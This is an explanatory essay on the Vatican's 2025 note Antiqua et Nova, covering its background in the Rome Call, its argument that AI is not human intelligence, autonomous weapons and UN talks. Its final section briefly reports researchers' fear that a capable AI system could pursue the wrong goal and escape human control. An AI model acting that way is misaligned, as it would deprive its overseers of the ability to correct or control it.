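# Antiqua et Nova: the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence

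## From the Rome Call to the note, 2020 to January 2025

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a Catholic teaching document on artificial intelligence and its relation to human intelligence. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, two departments of the Vatican's central administration, issued it jointly. Pope Francis approved the text on 14 January 2025, and the departments published it on 28 January, the day the Church commemorates Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose account of the intellect the argument relies on. The Latin title means "ancient and new" and comes from the opening line, which alludes to Matthew's Gospel.

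The note has 117 paragraphs and 215 footnotes, in six parts. After a short introduction, the dicasteries describe what AI researchers mean by "intelligence". They then present an older philosophical and Christian understanding of the human mind, and conclude from the comparison that AI is a product of human intelligence, not a form of it. The fourth part gives general ethical principles, and the fifth applies them. The fifth part takes up half the document, with 59 paragraphs under ten headings that range from society and work to warfare and the relationship with God. The last part offers some reflections on wisdom.

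The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, whose prefect is Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, guards the Church's teaching on faith and morals. The Dicastery for Culture and Education, whose prefect is Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, looks after Catholic schools and universities and the Church's dealings with the arts and sciences. Both cardinals signed the note, along with a secretary from each department. The culture department had already worked on AI. It organises the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly meeting in Rome between technologists and representatives of the Church, and its Centre for Digital Culture has an AI research group, which published the book *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. The note cites about a hundred pages of the book in footnote 14, on the theology of the human person, and about a hundred in footnote 98, on ethics.

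A note ranks below an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name and one of the weightiest forms of ordinary papal teaching. The closing formula of *Antiqua et Nova* records that Francis approved the text and ordered its publication, so it has papal backing. But it is still the work of two departments, and a later pope can go beyond it in a document of higher rank, as Leo XIV did in May 2026 with the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*.

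In paragraph 5 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries say they are writing chiefly for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and also for anyone who thinks that technology should serve the human person and the common good. They often mention companies and governments but do not ask them to sign anything. Five years earlier, another Vatican body had asked companies and governments to sign the Rome Call.

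### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life is an institute that works to reconcile Church teaching on the sanctity of life with new questions in science and law, according to Fortune (2020). On 28 February 2020, it brought four outside partners together in Rome to sign its *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed as the Academy's president, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Dongyu Qu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Paola Pisano as Italy's minister of innovation. Fortune also reported that European Union officials signed, but the Rome Call's *The First Signatories* lists David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, only as a speaker at the event.

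The Call is a few pages long and covers ethics, education and rights. It borrows much of its language from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and does not mention God. At its centre are six principles:

- transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable;
- inclusion: everyone should be able to benefit from them;
- responsibility: people who design and deploy AI must do so responsibly and openly;
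- impartiality: no creating bias and no acting on it;
- reliability: which amounts to the statement that AI systems must work reliably;
- security and privacy: systems must work securely and respect the privacy of users.

In *The call*, on the Rome Call's current website, the third principle has become "accountability", explained as meaning that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The signatories make some sharper demands outside the list of principles. They say people must know when they are dealing with a machine. They also want to consider a "duty of explanation", which would require developers to make an algorithm's purpose and decision criteria understandable. And they want new regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

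These ideas come together in the term "algor-ethics", which the Call uses to mean ethics by design from the very start of an algorithm's development. Francis had already used the term in November 2019, and he explained it in the address he prepared for the day of the signing, which Paglia read on his behalf. That address, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020), described algor-ethics as an emerging discipline and as a bridge by which the principles of Catholic social teaching could enter digital technology, through a dialogue across disciplines. It named the principles of human dignity, justice, solidarity and subsidiarity. Subsidiarity is the rule that higher authorities should support lower ones and not take over what they can do themselves. Neither Francis nor the Academy specified how a team of engineers would apply these principles. The closest thing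 to a design requirement in the Call is that systems be able to give people information on the logic behind a decision.

Signing is voluntary. In the 2020 text the sponsors "express their desire to work together". The website says more firmly that signatories commit to comply with the principles, but neither version provides for inspections, reports or penalties. Three days after the signing, The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that the six values were already standard in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's. It added that the Call encouraged regulation without proposing a mechanism for it or restricting any risky technology. The article placed the Call among initiatives that critics call "ethics washing", meaning public commitments that deflect criticism and keep governments from intervening. It called for independent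 oversight, openness about how companies make decisions, and laws.

Most of this describes the text fairly, but the charge of keeping governments away fits the companies' possible motives better than Francis's. In the address he wrote for the signing, Francis warned that trusting the moral sense of researchers and developers would not be enough. He asked for intermediate social bodies that could express the ethical views of users and educators, which the Call did not set up.

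The list of signatories has nonetheless grown. Cisco signed on 24 April 2024 (Vatican, 2024). Eight universities joined at a summit attended by representatives of 36 universities (University of Notre Dame, *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*). Two more technology companies joined after the note was published: Qualcomm in June 2025 (De Persis, 2025, *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*) and Salesforce that October. The Rome Call's announcement of the Salesforce signing (2025) also lists representatives of all the world's major religions among the endorsers. In April 2021, Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation at the Academy as the project's permanent home. Its stated aims are ethical reflection, research and partnerships to spread the Call, and they do not include checking on signatories.

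The Call doesn't require signatories to publish anything an outsider could check, so it is hard to tell from the Call itself whether signing has changed what any of these companies do. At the ceremonies, signatories offer statements of intent. Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, spoke of deepening the company's existing commitment to trusted AI, which taken at face value implies continuity more than change. The Next Web reported Microsoft's claim that its internal ethics committee had caused it to give up significant sales, but the committee was the company's own and the claim came too early to be an effect of the Call. On the day Salesforce signed, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, who by then headed the Academy, said that the point was to translate ethics into practice. After more than five years, he was still describing this as work that companies were well placed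 to do.

### Francis's statements of 2023 and 2024

In *AI*, a report on the pope's interest in artificial intelligence, the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops describes the subject as one he made central only recently. He addressed it mainly in four statements over fifteen months, and the note draws on all of them.

The earliest was his speech to the Minerva Dialogues on 27 March 2023. In *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting*, Francis (2023) welcomed what he saw as a growing consensus on the values that developers should respect. To apply those values, he said, the key criterion for judging a new technology should be the dignity of every man and woman, and a technology is ethically sound to the extent that it helps people respect that dignity. He also raised two worries that the Call had barely touched. The first was that digital technology seemed, on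 the evidence so far, to have increased inequality in wealth and in political and social influence, and he asked whether national and international institutions were able to hold technology companies to account. The second concerned algorithms that judge people by their past. He argued that the data behind such judgments can carry society's prejudices, and that even data free of prejudice would leave out people's ability to change.

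Nine months later, Francis turned to states in his annual message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. The message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), was released on 14 December 2023, and its addressees include heads of state and government and the leaders of other religions. Its main addition was a call for the international community to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI, as *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI* (Zengarini, 2023) reported for Vatican News. Unlike the earlier pledge, which companies could choose to sign, a treaty would be legally binding. Francis also kept the older idea of developing algorithms ethically, which an unofficial summary of the message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), lists among his requests alongside regulation and oversight.

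The message for the World Day of Social Communications, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* (Francis, 2024), followed on 24 January 2024. It dealt with information and the way people speak to each other, and it introduced the phrase that later framed the note. By "wisdom of the heart" Francis meant a virtue that lets a person hold together the whole and its parts, and decisions and their consequences. He wrote that nobody can get it from a machine. *Pope's Communications Day message* (Merlo, 2024) treated this as the main point. Francis's appeal to wisdom differs from a treaty or a list of principles because it concerns the character of the people who use the technology, not the technology's design.

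On 14 June 2024, Francis spoke to the leaders of the Group of Seven wealthy democracies at their summit in southern Italy. He was the first pope to attend one, according to the Associated Press' *Pope Francis calls on global leaders to ensure AI remains human-centric* (2024). Because speakers had a time limit, he read only part of his five-page text aloud and the rest went into the official record, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*. The leaders may therefore not have heard everything that the note later quotes.

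The full text of *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024) is the most developed of the four. It describes AI as an unusual kind of tool. A person controls what a knife does, but a designer can build an AI system to make its own choices in pursuit of a goal. Francis then distinguishes choosing from deciding. A machine chooses when it picks one of several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. A decision also requires practical evaluation, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and which Francis reserves for human beings. He bases his demand for human control over the choices of AI programs on this distinction, and that demand includes a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

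Later in the speech he discusses software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will offend again, from categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison. It may also have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and an unpaid parking fine from years ago could count against someone. The judge formally makes the final decision but in practice may leave it to the program. The example illustrates the worry he raised in the Minerva speech.

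This speech also contains his fullest defence of the Rome Call, which he says he welcomed. He argues that people across the world disagree about values and how to rank them, and that a single global hierarchy may be out of reach. They can still find shared principles for settling particular dilemmas. Algor-ethics condenses these principles into a platform that religions, international organisations and large corporations can all support. On this view, the Call is deliberately thin, since a fuller text would have had fewer signatures. Francis does not leave the matter to the signatories alone, and devotes the last part of the speech to politics, which he says must create the conditions for good use of AI.

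### What the note took over

Of the note's 215 footnotes, 44 cite these four texts or the 2020 address. The G7 speech and the Peace message are cited in 14 each, the Communications message in eight, the Minerva speech in seven and the 2020 address in four; three footnotes cite two of these texts. The dicasteries present the whole document as a response to the call for wisdom of the heart, and in paragraph 42 they repeat the dignity test from the Minerva speech almost word for word. The note does not repeat the proposal for a binding treaty.

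Antiqua et Nova never names the Rome Call, in the body or in the footnotes, and never uses the word "algor-ethics". It does quote two speeches in which Francis praised or defended the Call. Paragraph 34 quotes his 2020 remark that human rights are a point of convergence in the search for common ground. In the original speech, that remark is in the middle of a paragraph that begins with algor-ethics and ends with praise for the Call "that you have signed today". The note also quotes two passages from his G7 speech, one on technology and power from just before his defence of the Call, and one on the technocratic paradigm (his name for treating every problem as technical) from just after it.

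Footnote 94 contains another trace of the Call. It repeats the values on which Francis had seen a consensus in 2023: inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability. The list nearly matches the Call's six principles, but it has equity in place of impartiality and omits responsibility. The overlap does not prove that the list came from the Call. Francis did not mention the Call in his 2023 speech, and The Next Web had observed in 2020 that companies were already using these values.

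The dicasteries give no reason for the silence. The most likely reason is that the two documents have different purposes. The Call had to be acceptable to IBM and to leaders of other faiths, while the note argues from a specifically Christian view of the person and is addressed first to those who teach it. The documents also differ in substance. Algor-ethics emphasizes design, while in paragraph 46 the dicasteries extend responsibility from developers to everyone who uses AI and follows its results. They attach footnote 94 to a sentence in that paragraph about regulation, which they say should keep every legal entity accountable for its use of AI and for all the consequences. They thus use values that companies endorsed voluntarily in 2020 to support a demand on lawmakers.

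## Why the note says AI is not human intelligence

The dicasteries base what they ask of developers, users and lawmakers on an account of what AI is, set out in paragraphs 7 to 35 of the note. They argue that AI researchers call a machine intelligent when it performs well, but that human intelligence involves more than performance because it belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives among other people and wants to know the truth. In their view, a machine can match the performance and still lack everything else. They conclude that AI carries out tasks without thinking.

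### Intelligence as performance

Researchers have judged machine intelligence by performance since the field began. For the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, the American computer scientist John McCarthy defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. In the similar test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Antiqua et Nova objects that such a test covers only certain intellectual tasks, leaving out emotion, creativity and the moral and religious sense, and that it ignores how the machine arrives at its answers. People who use the word "intelligence" for both humans and machines tend to assume that it means the same thing in both cases. Because of this risk, Antiqua et Nova includes a footnote explaining that even "predict" is a figure of speech when applied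 to a machine.

### What belongs to human intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* takes from Aquinas a distinction between two ways the same intelligence works. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth. A student who checks a proof line by line is using *ratio*. When she sees why the result had to be true, or that a whole is larger than its part, she is using *intellectus*. According to paragraph 14, *intellectus* comes before argument and supports it, since reasoning has to start from something the reasoner already sees. A footnote compares the distinction to one in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The resemblance is slight, because Kahneman's fast thinking is often wrong, while *intellectus* is by definition a grasp of the truth.

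In paragraph 16, the dicasteries say that spirit and matter together form a single human nature, rejecting the common picture of the soul as a sort of pilot inside the body. The soul reaches beyond the material world, but it does not normally know anything without the body. For the same reason, the dicasteries disagree with transhumanists, who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology, and with posthumanists, who expect technology to change people until they are no longer truly human. In footnote 9, they accuse both groups of treating the body as an obstacle. This is too sweeping as a description of everyone in those camps, since someone who wants to live to 150 in good health may value having a body.

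Human intelligence also depends on other people, because everyone learns with and through them. Christians trace this to a God who is himself a communion of three persons, but one can accept it without believing in the Trinity. Stefania Travagnin (2026), in *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"*, finds that the note's emphasis on relationships also resonates with Buddhist and Confucian thought. Buddhist agreement can hardly extend to the soul, since most Buddhist schools deny that there is a permanent self.

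Finally, people want to know why things are as they are, whether or not the answer is useful. The dicasteries call this an openness to truth, and for believers it ultimately leads to God. They see it in people who aren't scholars too, and their examples of intelligence in paragraph 27 include an artisan who sees a form others miss in a block of material and a friend who knows the right word to say.

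### What follows for machines

Paragraphs 30 to 33 contrast AI with this description. A machine learns from large stores of recorded human experience, whereas a person learns by growing up, with senses, feelings and a history. An illness, a reconciliation or a sunset can teach a person something that no device working only with data could learn.

The dicasteries draw two claims from this contrast. In paragraph 35 they say that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. This is easy to accept, because on their definition nothing without a human body and a human life could have it. In paragraph 12 they deny that AI can think at all. This is much harder to establish, since something might think in a way quite unlike ours. Their support is mostly in footnote 12, where they assert, more than argue, that machines can do "calculative" but not "critical" thinking and that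 human thought is a creative process that eludes programming.

*Antiqua et Nova* is also inconsistent about how long the difference will last. In paragraph 32 it says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships, which sounds like a description of today's technology. But in paragraph 31 it calls the limits of a logical-mathematical framework inherent. In footnote 10 it adds that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature", a claim that no AI performance could count against.

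The claim still has content. A perfect forgery of a painting is still a forgery because of its history. But everyone agrees on what a forgery is, and there is no such agreement on what thinking requires beyond performance. The dicasteries therefore need a theory of the mind to explain what the machine is missing, and its failures can't help them much. The National Catholic Register commentary *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* (2026) defends the distinction partly by citing the psychiatrist Ralph Lewis, who observes that current systems cannot continually absorb new information into what they have already learned. If engineers fix that, the commentary loses a piece of evidence, but footnote 10 is unaffected.

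### The functionalist's objection

Functionalism is the view that a mind is defined by what it does, so anything that performs the same functions has the same mental states. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince and avoid the cause, whether the creature runs on neurons or circuits. On this view, humans happen to develop intelligence through bodies, childhoods and friendships, but intelligence would not require them.

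A functionalist could also object that the note groups her view with Turing's. His test considers only a machine's answers, while she cares about the internal states that produce them. She could deny that a machine was intelligent if it passed the test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Paragraph 34 adds to the confusion by using "functionalist" for people who value others according to the work they can do. That is a view about worth, and a philosopher can be a functionalist about minds while believing that all human beings matter equally.

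Pim Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, largely agrees with the dicasteries about existing systems but disagrees about future ones. Haselager, a professor at a Dutch institute for brain research, treats smartness and understanding as separate axes on a graph. AI has moved very far along the first and, in his view, nowhere along the second. Yet he thinks a materialist can reasonably expect researchers to explain understanding one day and build it. Part of his evidence is an exchange from 2020, in which he told a chatbot that he had lost control over his fingers and it suggested looking for them on a hand. He argued that such blunders show that chatbots work by correlating words, and that this mechanism will remain even when the blunders become rare. That may be so, but a chatbot from 2020 is weak evidence about systems that now work through long chains of reasoning.

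The best reply to functionalists is that nobody has shown that functions are enough. In *The Soul Is More Than Software*, an article for the Catholic magazine Commonweal, Thomas Banchoff (2025) calls two beliefs articles of faith: that computers might become conscious, and that the brain alone produces human intelligence. He is right about the evidence, but nobody has shown that functions are not enough, either. Banchoff grants that the gulf between human and machine intelligence may close if science ever reduces consciousness and free will to material causes that machines can replicate. Footnote 10 doesn't include this qualification. Readers who already believe in the soul will find the dicasteries' position coherent, but these paragraphs mostly describe the alternative to functionalism and offer other readers very little argument against functionalism itself.

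### Robots and angels

In paragraph 31, the dicasteries describe AI as lacking a physical body. Mark Graves, who has degrees in computer science and theology, disputes this in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*. He argues that AI has a different kind of body in its hardware and software, and more obviously in robots and self-driving cars. In his view, if intelligence and agency emerge from embodied systems, this embodiment has some moral significance even though it is not biological.

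In paragraph 16, the dicasteries deny that the body is a shell around a core. That description fits a robot rather well, because engineers can copy its program into another machine and scrap the old one. A robot also doesn't feel hunger. Haselager makes a similar point when he says that comparing parrots to language models insults the parrots, since a parrot at least knows what hunger is like. But on the dicasteries' own account, a living body isn't enough for intellect. They hold that the power to abstract sets humans apart from animals, so a parrot has no intellect even though it has a living body and feelings.

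Catholic tradition implies that a mind doesn't need a body. Angels, in this tradition, are created minds without bodies, and Aquinas devoted fifteen questions of his *Summa Theologiae* to them. Footnote 34 quotes Pseudo-Dionysius, an early Christian writer who thought human souls at their best worthy of conceptions like those of the angels. This doesn't contradict paragraph 17, which concerns only how the *human* spirit knows. But if intellects without bodies are possible, AI's lack of a body cannot show that it has no intellect, and paragraphs 31 and 33 rely quite heavily on that lack.

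Dhananjay Jagannathan, who taught an undergraduate philosophy seminar on this subject, offers a better argument in a 2024 essay for Public Discourse. He wanted an account of mind that would not simply favour creatures like us, and he found one in Aquinas, for whom having a mind means being free of material limits in two ways. The intellect can grasp the nature of things (what a horse is, not just this horse), and the will sets its own goals. On this account, angels have both freedoms. Jagannathan argues that language models have neither, because they only synthesise what people have already represented and have no purposes of their own. He compares their output to an echo in a cave, which nobody mistakes for the speech of rocks.

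Angels are also a poor model for computers. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* points out that Aquinas's angels know by intuition (*intellectus*), without needing to reason step by step (*ratio*). If a computer has either of these abilities, it is *ratio*.

In *Anthropology and Social Ethics for our Technological Future* (2025), Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, welcomes the note's stress on bodies and relationships but doubts that one can describe them apart from technology, since people only ever approach the true and the good with tools. The dicasteries could accept this and still keep the distinction between human and artificial intelligence, as spectacles help a person see without seeing anything themselves. But his point does make it harder to treat time spent with a machine as a retreat from reality, as the dicasteries tend to do in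 paragraph 63.

I think Jagannathan's version is the most worth defending, but it depends on the claim that language models only rearrange what people have already thought, which was easier to maintain in December 2024 than it is now.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and bears on how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He had guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification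 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

Several of the note's claims about AI now look hard to defend. In paragraph 8, the dicasteries describe AI systems as typically "narrow" and say that most rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction. Claude is a general-purpose model, and the mathematical proof it helped produce is logical deduction from beginning to end. Footnote 12, which contrasts "calculative" machines with creative humans, looks even harder to defend. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that people prize the problem partly because solving it should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams adds that the proof is too long and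 too rough for anyone to say yet how much its ideas will offer other areas of mathematics. If those ideas prove fertile, the word "calculative" and the comparison to an echo will both describe Claude's work poorly.

Paragraph 32's claim that AI has only a fraction of the mind's capacities is easier to defend. Williams notes that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding.

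The distinction between *intellectus* and *ratio* fits the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis surprisingly well, at least as it applies to the human mathematicians. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the argument would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge released no paper explaining it. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has posted a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. So in late November mathematicians knew that every step was valid but did not yet see why the result is true.

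A proof that we cannot read may still make sense to whatever found it, so our not seeing it doesn't mean that Claude didn't. If *intellectus* comes before reasoning and supports it, as paragraph 14 says, then someone had to see where to begin and which of countless possible steps were worth taking. Alpöge saw some of this. For the rest, the dicasteries would have to say either that Claude grasped something too or that it only imitated reasoning, and footnote 10 commits them to imitation.

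But a valid proof is still valid if a machine produced it by imitation. Imitation friendship may leave a person without something a friend would have given, whereas a theorem is equally true whatever found the argument for it. The whole difference between human and machine must then lie in what happens inside the prover, and the proof can't settle that for either side. The proof therefore doesn't refute footnote 10, but nothing else could have refuted it either.

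### Worth, empathy and idols

The dicasteries' argument about human worth doesn't require machines to be unintelligent. In paragraph 34 they warn that if people equate human intelligence with AI too closely, they may come to value one another for what they can do. They hold that every person has equal worth because God made humans in his own image, and that this includes an unborn child, an unconscious patient and an old person who is suffering. If worth doesn't depend on ability, a more capable machine doesn't reduce anyone's worth.

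This is in some tension with the rest of the text, because the dicasteries also call intelligence an expression of the divine image, and in footnote 16 they quote Augustine, who located that image in reason itself. Paragraph 15 eases the tension by treating the capacity to understand as part of human nature, however well a person exercises it. Someone who does not believe in God will want a different foundation for human dignity, and human rights cannot supply it here, because the dicasteries base those rights on dignity.

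The claims about empathy depend more on the disputed premises. In paragraph 61 the dicasteries write that no AI can genuinely experience empathy, because emotions involve the whole person and above all the body. Following the philosopher Edith Stein, they take empathy to mean grasping what another person is living through while knowing that the experience is not one's own. Banchoff thinks AI cannot experience empathy now but is far from certain that this will stay true. A machine that simulated empathy better would still not meet the dicasteries' definition unless it began to feel.

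The note's rule against passing machines off as persons is easier to defend, because doing so would deceive people even if the machine had feelings. According to paragraph 62, doing it for fraudulent purposes is a grave wrong. The rule doesn't settle the case of someone who knows she is talking to a machine. Graves asks why a relationship should count as inauthentic if a person enters it knowingly. The dicasteries answer that people become who they are through relationships with others, and they worry especially about children who learn from chatbots to treat people as dispensers of information. This worry is partly a prediction about how children develop, which researchers could study without settling whether machines have minds.

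Paragraphs 104 to 107 extend the warning to religion. The Psalms describe idols that have mouths but cannot speak. AI can speak, or seems to, and the dicasteries think this makes it more seductive than a statue. Since people built it and trained it on human material, those who treat it as a higher being end up worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a related danger in treating AI as an authority over knowledge. It argues that people could petition the God of the Middle Ages for his reasons, because he was a judge, while a machine without a mind can only dictate. Chatbots do give reasons when asked, but those may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

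### Who can be responsible

In paragraph 39, the dicasteries define a moral agent as someone who makes free decisions, accepts their consequences and can listen to a conscience. Only persons qualify, so people must be responsible for what a machine does. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary sympathetic to the note, compares AI to a high-speed train, which is faster than any pedestrian but still needs someone to decide which cities it should connect. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because trains do not find their own routes, and the dicasteries acknowledge in paragraph 45 that some AI systems follow paths humans cannot reconstruct.

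Graves, by contrast, argues that because AI agents already act on their own, the Church should help guide their moral development and not only list what they lack. I don't see why the dicasteries should resist this, since a company can train a model to refuse cruel requests and still answer for what the model does. A machine would undermine paragraph 39 only if people could sensibly blame it and its apology meant something. Greater skill alone would not be enough. Claude's part in the Riemann proof does not meet that standard. Rubinstein calls it the Alpöge–Claude proof, so mathematicians are already crediting both, but only Alpöge would have had to answer for it if the checks had failed.

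## What the note says about weapons, work and the dangers of AI

*Antiqua et Nova* objects most firmly to machines that kill without a human decision, because it holds that only a person can answer for an action. The objection appears in paragraphs 98 to 103, which deal with war and also contain most of the note's discussion of catastrophic risk. The note applies the same idea of responsibility to jobs, hospitals, schools and privacy, but far less definitely.

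### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon system can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. In paragraph 99, the dicasteries warn that such weapons make war more viable and work against the Catholic principle that a state may fight in self-defence only as a last resort. The prospect of losing soldiers gives a government a strong reason to keep negotiating, and that reason is weaker if it can send machines instead. The dicasteries also fear an arms race, and they quote Francis's observation that remote control has already made people colder about the destruction they cause.

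This argument is weaker against autonomy in particular than it looks, because a drone with a human pilot also keeps soldiers at home, and so does a long-range missile. Body armour makes fighting less dangerous for soldiers too, and nobody wants to ban it. Autonomy may well add to the effect of remote control, but *Antiqua et Nova* cites no evidence on how much.

Antiqua et Nova objects specifically to autonomous weapons because machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment. Paragraph 100 quotes Francis's G7 speech: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." A soldier with a man in his sights may notice that the man is trying to surrender, or may decide that a lawful shot would still be wrong. When an autonomous weapon fires, a commander may have judged the operation as a whole, but nobody has judged whether to kill that particular man. The objection holds even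 though the commander is still responsible, since paragraph 46 holds people answerable for the power they delegate.

According to the note, Francis urged reconsidering the development of lethal autonomous weapons and prohibiting their use, but he did not call for a ban on building them. For AI in armaments generally, paragraph 103 calls only for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny". Software that recommends targets to an officer would therefore face scrutiny rather than prohibition, even if the officer had twenty seconds to approve each one. Francis wanted "ever greater and proper human control", but neither he nor the note specified how much time or information a person needs before an approval counts as control.

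The main argument against banning such weapons is that they could spare civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and doesn't panic or seek revenge for a dead friend. Human soldiers don't set a very high standard either. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians. If machines killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more deaths among the people the laws of war exist to protect.

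The dicasteries do not discuss this. Their rule concerns who chooses, so it would still apply if the weapons became more accurate, but then they have to accept that following it might sometimes lead to more civilian deaths. They could also reply that a government able to attack cheaply and with few deaths may attack more often, so total deaths might not fall even if each strike kills fewer people. The worry about last resort is stronger as part of this reply than on its own. Arkin later supported a moratorium until the technology could meet the legal standard, so in practice he and the Vatican are closer than their arguments suggest.

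### The talks at the UN

Vatican diplomats, who represent the Holy See (the Church's central government), ask for more than the note does. Five months before it was published, they were already calling for a moratorium at a UN expert meeting in Geneva, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024). A later statement by the Holy See (2025) in New York backed negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It aptly compared weapons without meaningful human control to landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the diplomats repeated the appeal in February 2026, while the United States was speeding up its own development of military AI, including autonomous weapons.

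The Holy See's diplomats give their fullest statement on autonomous weapons in a paper for a November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed these weapons for more than ten years. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the paper's central demand, a moratorium on development and use, with a specific prohibition on systems that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental casualties. A binding instrument would regulate other systems, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). This proposal is more precise than anything in the note. For example, a system that shoots down incoming missiles may strike its targets without direct human intervention and endanger nobody. Under the proposal, a state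 could perhaps keep such a system once the moratorium ended.

The paper also contains a partial answer to Arkin. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. The diplomats hold that both judgments need human virtues that no machine can exercise, as InfoVaticana reports. This is doubtful for distinguishing fighters from civilians, since much of that task is perception, which machines are good at. It is more convincing for proportionality, where someone has to weigh lives against a military advantage and there is no agreed scale for a program to apply. The diplomats also raise a danger that greater accuracy would not remove: the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and quickly escalate a conflict.

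Before the conference opened, an expert group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The report set out elements of a possible instrument but did not decide what kind of instrument it should be. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that in August the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", and that in late October Pope Leo XIV encouraged states to act. Halfway through the conference, the campaigners at Stop Killer Robots published their own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

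That was not enough, because the convention needs the consent of all 128 parties. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Farge writes that some observers now want a process outside the convention. Willing states wrote the landmine treaty that way. But such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the big arms producers that blocked binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out.

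### Existential risk, misuse and loss of control

In paragraph 101, Antiqua et Nova discusses existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It attributes the concern to "some AI researchers" and links it to weapons, saying it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. The note says this danger deserves serious attention.

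In paragraph 100 of the note, Francis's reason for wanting a ban on autonomous weapons is that machines lack moral judgment. That objection would apply equally to a weapon that could only ever kill one person. Some summaries instead present existential risk as his reason. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) comes close to this when it says he addressed "the existential threat posed by autonomous weapons systems" in 2024, and then quotes his line about machines choosing to kill.

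Tying existential risk to weapons also leaves out much of what worries those researchers. Many of them fear that a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal, whether or not anyone had armed it. The dicasteries come closest to this in paragraph 45, in the part on general ethics, where they warn that people may become less able to control AI models as the models learn more independently. But they also hold that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned them. In paragraph 102, they rank "theoretical risks" below the more immediate concern that people with malicious intentions will misuse the technology.

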